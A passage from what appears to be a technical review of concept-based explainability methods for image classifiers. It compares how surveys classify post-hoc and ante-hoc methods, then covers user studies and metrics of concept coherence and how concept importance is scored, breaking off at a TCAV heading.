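Schwalbe's review classifies methods along seven axes. One is whether a method modifies the network. Methods that change the network so that it represents certain concepts *enforce* those concepts, and methods that leave it unchanged are post-hoc. Other axes include whether the concepts come with labels, which part of a layer the method analyses, and how it measures the distance between two concepts. Schwalbe calls post-hoc methods *concept localization* if a person supplies the concepts and *concept mining* if the method finds them. ACE and ICE are concept mining methods.

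Some methods can be either post-hoc or ante-hoc. Neural Stethoscopes are small networks that researchers attach to the layers of a larger one and train to predict a concept. Schwalbe notes that they can be used to enforce the concept or to analyse the network afterwards. Their role presumably depends on whether the large network's weights can change while the small networks are trained.

Gupta and Narayanan call a method post-hoc if it discovers concepts after the model is trained, and ante-hoc if it discovers them during training.

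Lee and colleagues cross post-hoc and ante-hoc with supervised and unsupervised:

| | Extracted after training (post-hoc) | Enforced in the model (ante-hoc) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Concept activation vectors | Concept bottleneck models |
| Unsupervised | ACE, ICE, CRAFT, MCD | ProtoPNet |

The two columns can overlap, since "after training" describes when a method is applied and "enforced" describes what it does to the model. A method that extracts concepts from a trained network and then forces the prediction through them fits both. The term "enforced" may come from Schwalbe, who is a coauthor. The rows can also mislead. Lee and colleagues cite label-free concept bottleneck models among the supervised methods, as a way to reduce labeling, even though these models need no concept labels from people.

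Poeta and colleagues wrote partly for people who need to choose a method, and a user reaches their nine categories by answering at most three questions:

| Can the user modify the model? | Are there concept labels? | Third question | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Which explanation? How concepts relate to a class | Class-concept relationship | Concept activation vectors |
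| No | Yes | Which explanation? What single units detect | Node-concept association | Network Dissection |
| No | No | – | Post-hoc unsupervised | ACE, ICE, CRAFT, MCD |
| Yes | Yes | On the same dataset? Yes | Joint training | Concept bottleneck models |
| Yes | Yes | On the same dataset? No | Concept instillation | Post-hoc concept bottleneck models |
| Yes | No | What kind of concept? Clusters | Concept basis | SENN, BotCL |
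| Yes | No | What kind of concept? Prototypes | Prototype-based | ProtoPNet |
| Yes | A few | – | Hybrid | Sarkar and colleagues' model |
| Yes | No, but another model can create them | – | Generative | Label-free concept bottleneck models |

Network Dissection compares each unit's activations with image regions that people have labelled, and gives the unit the concept whose regions its activations overlap most. Only three of the nine categories deal only with discovering concepts without concept labels: post-hoc unsupervised, concept basis and prototype-based.

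Whether someone can modify a model depends on their situation as well as on the method. Elsewhere, Poeta and colleagues define the same division by properties of the method alone. In one definition, explainable-by-design methods use concepts while training the model. In another, the model has an intermediate layer of concepts that influence the prediction. Sarkar and colleagues' model meets only the first definition, because it learns concepts during training but its main prediction bypasses them. Poeta and colleagues note the bypass but still count the model as explainable by design.

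Kůr and colleagues present a mathematical framework with a short overview of the field. They classify methods by whether the concepts take part in the prediction, regardless of how the concepts were obtained or the model was trained. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models therefore count as explainable by design, as long as they have no residual layer that lets information bypass the concepts.

Under this criterion, one and the same set of concepts can be on both sides. Take a trained classifier f(x) = g(h(x)) and a discovery method with encoder E and decoder D. Inserting the encoder and decoder gives a second classifier:

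f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x))))

f does not use the concepts to make its predictions, so they are a post-hoc explanation of f. But f_A computes every prediction from the concepts, and Kůr and colleagues show that it can be written in the same form as their explainable-by-design models. Zhang and colleagues computed f_A for ICE to measure how much information their concepts had lost, whereas FaCT uses f_A as the classifier.

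Sinha and Zhang divide concept-based models only into supervised and unsupervised ones, not into post-hoc and ante-hoc. Their introduction still shows how easily the latter two are confused. It cites ACE both as a post-hoc method for trained models and, alongside ProtoPNet, as an architecture that uses concepts during prediction. Only the first description is correct, because ACE changes neither the network nor its predictions.

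### Gupta and Narayanan's list

Gupta and Narayanan sort discovery methods in particular into post-hoc and ante-hoc. This is their list in full:

| | Type | Methods | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Superpixels | ACE, CocoX | Cluster image segments |
| Post-hoc | Cooperative attribution | ConceptSHAP | Shares out credit among concepts to find a complete set |
| Post-hoc | Autoencoders | PACE | Compresses activations into concepts, with one autoencoder per class |
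| Post-hoc | Causality | MCD; Alipour and colleagues' method | Cluster activations into subspaces; alter images with a pretrained generator |
| Post-hoc | Probes | ACDTE; McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero | Cluster segments of similar images; test for known chess concepts |
| Post-hoc | Convex optimization | Schut and colleagues' study of AlphaZero | Solves for a small vector that meets a concept's constraints |
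| Ante-hoc | Saliency | HINT, Concept Graphs | Locate concepts with saliency maps |
| Ante-hoc | Slot attention | Stammer and colleagues' concept learner | Splits an image's representation into slots |
| Ante-hoc | GANs | EPE, StylEx, Dissect, img2tab; methods by Charachon, Augustin, Tran, O'Shaughnessy and their colleagues | Mostly train image generators |
| Ante-hoc | Human interaction | iCSNs; Stammer and colleagues' concept learner again | Let users correct the concepts |

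A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that makes images and a second network trained to distinguish them from real ones.

The survey's types are based on different kinds of property. "Superpixels" describes a method's input, "autoencoders" the tool it uses, and "causality" what it is meant to establish, so MCD could equally be listed under clustering. The two AlphaZero studies examine a chess program rather than an image classifier, and McGrath and colleagues tested it for concepts that people already had. ICE appears in a different part of the survey, on how to represent concepts, and the list has no entry for CRAFT or for matrix factorization in general.

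### Two ante-hoc entries that explain trained classifiers

The researchers behind HINT wanted to know whether networks trained on narrow labels such as "husky" and "Persian cat" also represent broader categories such as "mammal". Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, studied VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, all of them already trained on ImageNet. For each category, their method works as follows:

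1. Compute a saliency map at a chosen layer, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and keep the locations where it is at least 0.5.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the activations at those locations from the activations for other categories and for the background.
3. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to this classifier with Shapley values, which credit a neuron for what it adds to many random groups of other neurons.

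In one layer of VGG-19, the same neuron contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore". The classifier for "bird" also responded to car wheels, because the two categories share neurons.

HINT trains only the small linear classifiers, so it is post-hoc by Gupta and Narayanan's own criterion. It also doesn't discover concepts without labels. Its categories come from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between their meanings, and HINT automatically finds the neurons that go with them. The misplacement may come from confusing HINT with another method of the same name. Gupta and Narayanan also mention a HINT term in the loss of networks that learn from user feedback, which is hard to reconcile with a method that leaves the network unchanged.

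StylEx does involve a lot of training, but the network it trains is an image generator. As *Explaining in Style* (2021) describes, the generator learns to make a copy x′ of an image x, and its loss includes the term

L_cls = D_KL[C(x′) || C(x)]

C is the classifier that StylEx is meant to explain, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose C gives the original photograph a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, but gives the copy 60% and 40%. The term is 0.6·ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. It is zero if C gives both images the same probabilities.

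An ordinary GAN may leave out visual details that matter to a particular classifier, and this term pushes the generator to include them. The generator also receives the output that C is supposed to give for the new image. Both additions help ensure that the generated image's style settings include attributes that affect C's decision. They make sense only if C already gives meaningful outputs, so StylEx is post-hoc too.

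Gupta and Narayanan may have classified methods by whether they train a generator. They count Alipour and colleagues' method, which explains classifiers with a pretrained generator, as post-hoc. But if training an extra network made a method ante-hoc, PACE and every sparse autoencoder would have to be reclassified as ante-hoc. Timing is a useful criterion only if it is relative to the training of the classifier that the concepts explain.

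Some other ante-hoc entries look doubtful even from Gupta and Narayanan's descriptions. Tran and colleagues' method identifies which concepts were present and which were absent when a model made a particular prediction, and Concept Graphs clusters a network's weights to find which concepts they detect. Both sound like analyses of a trained model. Stammer and colleagues' concept learner fits the ante-hoc category better because one part learns concepts and another uses them to make predictions.

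### Where ProtoPNet and SENN went

Gupta and Narayanan leave ProtoPNet and SENN, two of the clearest examples of ante-hoc discovery, out of the ante-hoc half of their list. They discuss ProtoPNet under concept representations, and SENN, together with Sarkar and colleagues' model, under ways to improve a model. Anyone who uses the list to compare post-hoc with ante-hoc discovery will therefore mostly compare ACE and MCD with image generators and saliency maps.

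That comparison leaves out the main trade-off. With ProtoPNet or SENN, the user has to choose the number of concepts before training and may lose some accuracy, in return for a classifier that predicts from its concepts. HINT and StylEx leave the classifier and its accuracy unchanged, so they can't show whether this trade-off is worthwhile. ProtoPNet also needs neither a GAN nor human feedback, though the list could suggest that ante-hoc discovery usually requires one or the other.

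### Four hard cases

The next table classifies StylEx, ProtoPNet, post-hoc concept bottleneck models and FaCT by all five criteria. "Stated" marks a placement given in the survey, and "inferred" marks one worked out here from the survey's criterion.

| | StylEx | ProtoPNet | Post-hoc concept bottleneck model | FaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwalbe: does the method modify the network? | Post-hoc (inferred) | Enforced (stated) | Unclear (inferred) | Enforced (inferred) |
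| Gupta and Narayanan: does discovery happen after training or during it? | Ante-hoc (stated) | Ante-hoc (inferred) | Post-hoc (stated) | Post-hoc (inferred) |
| Lee and colleagues: post-hoc or ante-hoc, supervised or unsupervised? | Post-hoc, unsupervised (inferred) | Ante-hoc, unsupervised (stated) | Post-hoc, supervised (inferred) | Post-hoc, unsupervised (inferred) |
| Poeta and colleagues: can the user modify the model? | Post-hoc, unsupervised (inferred) | By design, prototype-based (stated) | By design, concept instillation (stated) | By design, concept basis (inferred) |
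| Kůr and colleagues: do concepts take part in prediction? | Post-hoc (inferred) | By design (stated) | By design, if there is no residual layer (stated) | By design (inferred) |

Many of these placements are inferences because the surveys are older than some of the methods or have a narrower scope. Schwalbe's review dates from March 2022. Poeta and colleagues published theirs in 2025 but searched only for papers up to July 2023, so it omits Discover-then-Name, UCBM and FaCT. In 2024, Lee and colleagues still suggested that vision researchers could borrow sparse autoencoders from work on language models.

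StylEx came out early enough for all five surveys to include, but Poeta and colleagues' tables of methods omit it. Schwalbe covers only methods that tie concepts to a network's own activations. The attributes StylEx finds are settings of the generator, so it fits only loosely in that row.

Schwalbe's criterion does not clearly classify post-hoc concept bottleneck models because the review puts two methods that resemble them in different categories. Schwalbe classifies CME, which reads concepts from a trained network and then trains a decision tree or a logistic regression on them, as post-hoc. Semantic bottlenecks also start from a trained network, but they turn one layer into concepts and retrain the later layers, and Schwalbe classifies them as enforced. Poeta and colleagues put CME and post-hoc concept bottleneck models in the same category, concept instillation, so CME is post-hoc in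 Schwalbe's survey but not in theirs.

Lee and colleagues' row lists post-hoc concept bottleneck models and FaCT as post-hoc, based on the "after training" half of their definition, although the "enforced" half would make both ante-hoc.

### Which disagreements matter

All five criteria agree on ProtoPNet, for which "enforced", "ante-hoc" and "explainable by design" mean the same thing. The disagreement over StylEx is factual, and Gupta and Narayanan misclassify it by their own definition. As a result, a reader who needs to explain a classifier already in use might pass over StylEx, believing it requires training a new one.

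The surveys agree on the procedure behind post-hoc concept bottleneck models and disagree only about how to classify them. The classification matters because readers apply the advantages and drawbacks listed for a category, including claims about faithfulness, to every method in it, and a borderline method may have only some of them.

Poeta and colleagues recommend post-hoc methods when a model's performance cannot be compromised, because these methods leave the model unchanged. That reasoning does not apply to post-hoc concept bottleneck models, although Gupta and Narayanan label them post-hoc. These models have a new final classifier and can be much less accurate than the original network, as Schrodi and colleagues found on CUB.

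The label "explainable by design" can also wrongly suggest that a method requires training a new model. Poeta and colleagues write that such methods work only when the user trains a model from scratch, but concept instillation, one of their own by-design categories, starts with a trained network. A hospital that has a trained classifier and no means to train another might needlessly rule out a post-hoc concept bottleneck model.

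FaCT is also hard to label. Calling it "post-hoc" suggests that it works on any trained classifier, but it needs a B-cos network. A sparse autoencoder extracted its concepts after the network's weights were frozen, so "by-design" wrongly suggests that the network learned them while learning to classify.

The labels also affect what users expect to do with the concepts. Poeta and colleagues name *concept intervention* as an advantage of explainable-by-design models, where an expert changes a concept score to see how the prediction changes. Concept intervention also works with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, although a user wouldn't expect this from Gupta and Narayanan's label. Poeta and colleagues call Sarkar and colleagues' model explainable by design, but intervention doesn't work for its main prediction.

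## Coherence of the discovered concepts

Setting a concept score to zero is only informative if the score stands for a single pattern. If the score rises for tyres, windows and road alike, nobody can tell which of them affected the prediction. A concept is *coherent* if its examples resemble one another and differ from those of other concepts. Coherence is easy to confuse with two related properties. A concept is *meaningful* if people agree about what it is, and *stable* if the method finds it again when run with other images or another random seed.

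Suppose a method returns forty crops of the same blurry grey texture from photographs of police vans. The concept is coherent because the crops resemble each other and look nothing like the crops of tyres and windows. But if one person calls the texture asphalt, another fog and a third a concrete wall, the concept isn't very meaningful. If a second run splits the crops between two other clusters, the concept isn't stable either.

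A concept can also be meaningful without being coherent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) gives an example from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's image vectors, in which one concept covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. The concept is easy to name ("pool"), but the pictures have little in common. CLIP learned from captions, which use the same word for all of them.

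### Odd ones out

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the coherence of ACE's concepts on 30 people. In each question, participants had to find the one image out of six that didn't belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts. Participants found the odd image 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled ones, where guessing would give 17%.

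These scores show that the fifteen ACE concepts were coherent, but they are weaker evidence about the rest. With up to 25 clusters for each of 100 classes, ACE could return 2,500 concepts. Even if a tenth of them were incoherent, a random sample of fifteen would include no incoherent ones about one time in five. Adding participants would not solve this, because they would all judge the same fifteen. The test was also too easy to rank the two kinds of concept. Their scores of 99% and 97% differ by about a third of a question per person.

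In a second questionnaire, participants saw four segments from one concept next to four random segments from the same class, and picked the more meaningful set. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym (a figure caption in the paper gives 55%), and 77% of the descriptions used one of the two most common words.

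For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". They probably all saw the same thing and disagreed about how much of it the concept covered. This disagreement matters to anyone using the explanation, because a classifier that relies on faces behaves differently from one that relies on whole people.

### Telling the concepts of one class apart

Grobrügge and colleagues set a harder task. They showed 41 people an image with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, and asked which concept the region belonged to. Participants also marked the concepts they found recognisable and described each of these in one or two words. The researchers compared the descriptions using word vectors, which are close together for words with similar meanings.

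| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts rated recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Recognisable, with a description no other concept received | 61% | 38% | 38% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

ACE's 43% is far below the 99% in its own test, but the two tests don't contradict each other. It is easier to spot a tyre among five pieces of sky than to decide which of five police-van concepts a new region belongs to. The second task requires the concepts to differ from one another, and ACE sometimes returns near-duplicates.

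MCD's concepts had the same problem, but worse. Participants recognised half of them but matched regions to the correct concept only 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Grobrügge and colleagues observed that MCD's concepts for a class were so similar that people could recognise each one but not tell them apart.

Part of HU-MCD's lead may come from how it displays concepts, since MCD's blocky maps can make even a good concept hard to recognise. The study covered ten classes and excluded participants who scored below 20%.

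Bianchi, Campi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, used a similar task to compare CRAFT with their own method, ABC. ABC takes its crops from regions where groups of the network's channels respond strongly, and factorizes their activations with NMF. It then cleans up the result:

- It tries different numbers of concepts and keeps the set whose crops are most similar to one another in the network's activations.
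- It drops any concept whose crops have an average cosine similarity below 0.5.
- It merges concepts whose directions have a similarity above 0.85.

For "volcano", the clean-up removed one incoherent concept and merged two that both showed clouds and smoke. Each class was left with 4 to 12 concepts.

Participants saw one image and chose which of three groups of five images showed the same concept. The 216 people whose answers were included scored 94.9% on ABC's concepts and 69.3% on CRAFT's. People with machine-learning expertise did no better than the others.

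This is a large difference, but the study can't separate the effect of the crops from that of the clean-up. CRAFT returned ten concepts per class without any filtering, and Bianchi and colleagues themselves suggest that overlap among those ten confused people. Running the same filter on CRAFT's concepts would separate the two effects. Filtering can also discard a pattern that the classifier relies on. The researchers set both thresholds by looking at examples.

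Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate the interpretability of concepts from FaCT on a five-point scale. The volunteers rated 200 randomly chosen concepts, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and 60 of the network's own channels. They rated FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the channels at both depths. The random sample makes the result more representative than one based on selected examples. However, these ratings measure meaningfulness more directly than coherence, and the study didn't include concepts from any other discovery method.

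Each volunteer saw some concepts with the relevant pixels highlighted and others as plain images. Highlighting raised ratings by about half a point for early layers, and one concept, an upward-facing curve, gained 2.5 points. The published comparison covers concepts that people had rated 2.5 or lower without highlighting. This probably exaggerates the gain, because concepts selected for a low rating tend to get higher ratings the next time by chance.

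### Scoring coherence without people

FaCT's dictionaries have thousands of entries, too many for a questionnaire. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore proposed the C²-score, which uses DINOv2 to judge similarity in place of people. For each image, they average DINOv2's vectors over all pixels, giving more weight to pixels that contribute more to the concept. This produces one vector e per image that represents what the concept responded to. They then calculate

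consistency of a concept = Σ S_I · S_J · cos(e_I, e_J)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different images I and J, and S_I is the share of the concept's total activation that occurs in image I. For example, suppose a concept is active in three images with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the cosine similarities are 0.8 between the first two images, 0.6 between the first and third, and 0.7 between the last two, the consistency is

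2 · (0.5·0.3·0.8 + 0.5·0.2·0.6 + 0.3·0.2·0.7) = 0.444

The C²-score is the average consistency of all the concepts minus that of a "random" concept, which highlights random pixels in every image. The subtraction allows a fair comparison with methods like CRAFT, whose concepts each belong to a single class. Images of the same class resemble each other, so even random regions of them would appear consistent.

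FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, higher than the B-cos network's own channels (0.09) and the concepts from earlier methods in the comparison. The score covers only half of coherence, because it measures whether a concept's examples are alike but not whether two concepts are the same. Duplicate concepts were MCD's main weakness in the user study. The score also depends on the pixel maps, so a coherent concept with an inaccurate map would score poorly.

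An alternative is to compare concepts with parts that people have annotated. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe such a test, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2023 for networks with part prototypes, such as ProtoPNet. The test turns a concept's map into a region and scores the concept by how much that region overlaps with an annotated part, such as a beak.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object that this requires labels for every part and assumes that every concept corresponds to one of them. In their data, the annotations had no label for a ship's mast and were too coarse for the blaze on a dog's face. The objection is sound for methods that discover concepts freely. But annotated parts at least reflect what people see, whereas DINOv2 is another neural network and may rate images as similar for reasons people wouldn't recognise.

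Some measures share the name without measuring the same thing. Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TraNCE*, replace NMF with a non-linear autoencoder and report a "Coherence" score for their method and several others. They make one list of the network's predictions, f, and another of the predictions from the reconstructed activations, f̂, and calculate

γ² = |G_ff̂|² / (G_ff · G_f̂f̂)

This formula comes from signal processing. G_ff̂ measures how the two lists vary together at a given frequency, and G_ff and G_f̂f̂ measure how much each varies alone. The result is 1 if one list is a constant multiple of the other. The formula is closer to a measure of fidelity than of coherence because it does not compare a concept's examples.

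The scores also hardly differ between concept-based methods. On four classes with a ResNet50, ACE scored about 99%, and ICE, CRAFT and TraNCE scored between 99.4% and 100%. Participants in Grobrügge and colleagues' study couldn't tell ACE's concepts apart, and its high score doesn't help users who have that problem.

### Checking dictionary entries against labels

Klotz and colleagues match dictionary entries to human-labelled concepts using the F₁ score, which is twice the number of correct activations divided by the sum of the number of activations and the number of images labelled with the concept. For example, if 100 photographs are labelled as showing a striped belly and an entry is active in 80 photographs, 60 of which have that label, its F₁ score is 2·60/(80 + 100) = 0.67.

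Because one concept may be spread over several entries, the algorithm then searches for a second entry that covers what the first one missed. If this entry is active in 30 other photographs, 25 of them correctly, the pair scores 2·85/(110 + 100) = 0.81. The algorithm stops when adding another entry no longer improves the score or when the group reaches its maximum size, which was three in the main experiments.

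A good match could still be a coincidence, as when an entry for reeds matches a species that lives among them. The two datasets of image pairs guard against this. For synCUB, an image generator changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, while keeping the rest of the bird, its pose and the background the same. For synCOCO, it removed one kind of object from a scene. The researchers checked the results with a classifier and by hand.

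When a solid breast becomes spotted, the entries for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. Klotz and colleagues count 1 for a group of entries that switches on, −1 for one that switches off and 0 for no change. The score is the average for the added attribute minus the average for the removed one, so perfect entries would score 1 − (−1) = 2.

Both the matching score and the score for image pairs fell sharply when Klotz and colleagues replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations. The widely used *monosemanticity score*, which averages the similarity between images, weighted by how strongly they activate an entry, barely changed. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that its inventors designed it for single entries, not whole dictionaries. Even so, it is not much use for comparing methods, because it can't distinguish a trained dictionary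 from a random one.

This result also matters for the C²-score, whose formula is closely related. The C²-score adds pixel maps and subtracts the consistency of a random concept, which should help. But the entries of an untrained autoencoder are not quite random concepts, because they still respond to directions in real activations, so similar images may activate them together. Testing the C²-score on an untrained autoencoder would be a useful check.

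Simple classifiers trained on the same image vectors with the labels matched those labels much better than any of the autoencoders did. The vectors therefore contain information about these attributes that no small group of autoencoder entries isolates. Comparison with labels can also underrate an autoencoder, because a coherent entry for an unlabelled pattern doesn't raise its score.

### Coherence as a training objective

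Ante-hoc methods can include coherence in the loss, as BotCL does with its consistency term, L_con, and its distinctness term, L_dis. Wang and colleagues had paid online participants evaluate the resulting concepts, 20 per concept for handwritten digits and 30 for birds. Participants looked at images with a concept's attention map and chose phrases that described the highlighted regions, or "None of them" if they saw no consistent pattern. For comparison, they also judged random scribbles and regions that the researchers had annotated.

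| | Responses that named a pattern | Pairs of responses that matched exactly | Overlap between concepts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, annotated | 100% | 84% | 0.071 |
| Digits, BotCL | 83% | 58% | 0.199 |
| Digits, random | 12% | 16% | 0.438 |
| Birds, annotated | 95% | 60% | 0.512 |
| Birds, BotCL | 87% | 53% | 0.549 |
| Birds, random | 21% | 20% | 0.574 |

BotCL does well in the first two columns, especially for birds, where it comes close to the human annotations. The last column measures overlap, or how similar the answers were for different concepts. For birds, BotCL's overlap is closer to that of random scribbles than to that of the annotations, which weakens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that its concepts are mutually distinct. Participants mostly agreed that there was a pattern, but their answers show much less clearly that the pattern was different for each concept.

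Wang and colleagues also compared BotCL with post-hoc methods, using artificial images of simple shapes. Combinations of five shapes determined the class, and ten other shapes served as distractions. The researchers measured completeness (how reliably a concept covered its shape), purity (whether it covered only that shape) and distinctiveness (how much the concepts differed from one another). Higher scores are better for all three.

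| | Coverage | Purity | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 concepts: ACE | 0.662 | 0.274 | 0.084 |
| 5 concepts: k-means | 0.630 | 0.724 | 0.215 |
| 5 concepts: PCA | 0.458 | 0.170 | 0.298 |
| 5 concepts: BotCL | 0.618 | 0.453 | 0.281 |
| 15 concepts: ACE | 0.614 | 0.221 | 0.151 |
| 15 concepts: k-means | 0.816 | 0.978 | 0.272 |
| 15 concepts: PCA | 0.432 | 0.162 | 0.286 |
| 15 concepts: BotCL | 0.925 | 0.744 | 0.452 |

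BotCL had the best coverage and distinctiveness with 15 concepts, but it led on none of the three measures with five. K-means had the highest purity in both cases, and purity comes closest to measuring whether a concept's examples resemble each other. On this evidence, learning concepts during training doesn't make them more coherent than simple clustering does, although BotCL's concepts were far better for classification. ACE may have done poorly because it was designed for photographs.

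Wang and colleagues left SENN and ProtoPNet out of this comparison. They consider these methods not comparable because SENN's concepts cover the whole image and ProtoPNet needs many more concepts.

The user study didn't include a version of BotCL without the consistency term, so it doesn't establish that the term makes concepts look more coherent to people. On the artificial shapes, changing the weights of the two terms affected the measures, but people didn't judge those concepts.

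L_con may also do less than its name suggests, because it compares activations, which training can change. The network could satisfy L_con by giving a beak and a twig similar activations, without making the image regions any more alike. The classification loss discourages this only when the difference between beaks and twigs helps with the task. ABC also selects concepts by their similarity in activation space, but its network's weights are fixed, so it can't improve its score in this way. Its filter left concepts that people found easy to tell apart, which suggests that similarity in a fixed network is a reasonable guide to what people see.

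### Fragments of concepts

Sparse autoencoders also tend to fragment concepts within a single image. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) found in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that an entry for grass or a staircase often leaves holes in the object it should cover, while other entries take over neighbouring patches. They trace this partly to the loss, which treats each patch separately. Shuffling the patches of an image before training would not change the loss, so the loss does not favour explaining a lawn with one entry instead of five.

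Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's coefficients into a smooth part, which it estimates from the neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. For the smooth parts s, it adds a penalty to the loss:

Σ w_ij · ‖s_i − s_j‖²

The sum runs over neighbouring patches i and j, and w_ij is the weight of the connection between them. Suppose w_ij is 1. If two patches of grass use the same entry with a coefficient of 2, the penalty is 0. If they use different entries with that coefficient, the penalty is 2² + 2² = 8. A second penalty, for the local parts, instead favours contrast between neighbours.

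Mencattini and colleagues tested this on DINOv2's activations for ADE20K. They found the entry that best matched each labelled class and divided its F₁ score by that of a classifier trained with the labels. For TopK autoencoders, the average ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. A measure of how much more similar coefficients are within a labelled region than across regions rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The second improvement is less surprising, because the penalty directly favours similar coefficients in neighbouring patches. Ratings of the concept maps and of their consistency across images also improved, but a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave these ratings rather than people.

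The smoother concepts reconstruct the activations less accurately, especially where the activations change quickly from patch to patch. The standard autoencoder explained a larger share of the variance, and its advantage grew from 0.11 for the smoothest variation to 0.37 for the finest. Mencattini and colleagues describe this fine variation as the place "where concepts do not live". That may be true of lawns and ceilings, but a bird's eye or a narrow wing bar can distinguish two species, so a dictionary that makes large regions coherent could leave out details that a bird classifier needs.

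### General and specific entries

Some splitting is useful if the pieces form a hierarchy, with "rooster" under "chicken" and "chicken" under "bird". Grandien and colleagues looked for such hierarchies in six types of autoencoder, mostly by linking a specific entry to a general one if the general entry was nearly always active when the specific one was. They found sensible groups, though one entry for birds also included angels, probably because of the wings.

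The hierarchies were mostly two levels deep. Only one type of Matryoshka autoencoder, which varies how many entries may be active at once, produced much deeper ones, with about a third of its linked entries on the third level or below. Another type has a hierarchy built into its architecture, but the entries meant to be specific were no more specific than those meant to be general.

Even where the links between general and specific entries made sense, the activations often didn't follow them. One cause was feature absorption, in which the general entry stays inactive when the specific one is active. Grandien and colleagues also found a weaker form, in which both entries are active but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens. This makes it less reliable to inspect a concept by its strongest examples, as users normally do. If a clear picture of a rooster activates "rooster"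 strongly and "bird" weakly, the strongest examples of "bird" will include few roosters, and a user may conclude that the entry doesn't cover them.

### Different dictionaries from different runs

All these tests assess the concepts from one run, and another run may find different ones. With a post-hoc method, the classifier stays the same, so any differences come from the method or its data. When Fel and colleagues changed the images, the differences were small for k-means and NMF and larger for PCA. An ante-hoc method trains a new classifier when the seed changes, so two runs can produce different concepts even if each set is correct for its own classifier.

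Choi and colleagues ran tests on artificial activations, where the true dictionary is known, pairing each learned direction with a true one and calculating their cosine similarity. When all entries were equally common, a TopK autoencoder averaged 0.98 with about 3,000 entries but only 0.18 with about 12,000. Results also got worse when some concepts were much rarer than others, as they are in real photographs. ConSDL, their own method, recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

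*Archetypal* autoencoders are another remedy. Choi and colleagues explain that these autoencoders require every dictionary entry to lie within the convex hull of the activations, meaning it must be a weighted average of activations from real data. This keeps entries away from directions that no image produces and makes the dictionaries from different runs more alike. It is harder to establish how much the constraint helps compared with other remedies, because the studies used different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures. The constraint also doesn't guarantee coherence, since the average of a tyre's activations and a face's lies within the hull too.

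## Importance of a concept for a prediction

A coherent concept, such as the asphalt under police vans, may still make no difference to the prediction. Most methods therefore have a second step that scores each concept's importance for a class.

### Necessary, sufficient, or a share of the score

"Important" can mean three things. A concept is *necessary* if removing it changes the prediction, and *sufficient* if it produces the prediction without the other concepts. Its *share* of the class score is the amount it adds to that score.

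Suppose a network gives "basketball" a score of 8, of which 4 comes from the players' jerseys and 4 from the ball. If the runner-up class scores 3, either concept is enough to beat it, so each is sufficient but not necessary. If the runner-up scores 6, both concepts are needed to beat it, so each is necessary but not sufficient. Each concept contributes half the score in both cases, so its share alone doesn't determine whether it is necessary or sufficient.

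Ghorbani and colleagues defined a concept as important if it is necessary for the prediction. For example, they considered the object a class is named after necessary, but not the background colour. However, their method, ACE, ranked jerseys above the ball for the basketball class, which shows that intuition about the object is a poor guide. People can play basketball without jerseys, but nearly all the training photographs that the researchers checked contained one, so a jersey is a useful clue for a network that only has to predict the label. The ranking would be a fault in ACE only if the network relied more on the ball.

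### Coefficient times weight

A post-hoc method has to estimate importance, because the original classifier never computes anything from the concepts. The estimate is easiest at the last layer before the class scores. In many convolutional networks, all that remains there is to average the activations over the image and take a weighted sum. ICE, Zhang and colleagues' method, uses this to calculate

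contribution of concept i = uᵢ · (w·vᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the concept's average coefficient in the image, vᵢ is its direction, and w holds the class weights. In the earlier example, NMF approximated the activation (4, 3, 1) as 2.2·(2, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 0, 1) = (4.4, 2.2, 1). If the class weights are (1, 2, −1), the contributions are

concept 1: 2.2 · (1·2 + 2·1 − 1·0) = 8.8

concept 2: 1 · (1·0 + 2·0 − 1·1) = −1

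They add up to 7.8, which is the score of the reconstructed activation, apart from any constant bias. The original activation scores 9, and ICE's formula keeps the remaining 1.2 as a separate residual.

A concept can contribute a lot to a class's score without doing much to separate that class from another. Suppose a rival class has the weights (1, 1, 0). Concept 1 then contributes 6.6 to the rival, and concept 2 contributes nothing. Since concept 1 contributes 8.8 to the winning class, it favours that class by only 2.2. Similarly, FaCT found concepts behind both "basketball" and "volleyball", such as a jersey, which can add a lot to both scores without helping to tell the sports apart.

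ICE's weights are the same for every image only if the last step is linear. At an earlier layer, Zhang and colleagues average the derivative of the class score over many activations. A concept that raises the score in half the images and lowers it in the other half could then get a weight near zero. This is one reason they prefer the last layer.

### TCAV

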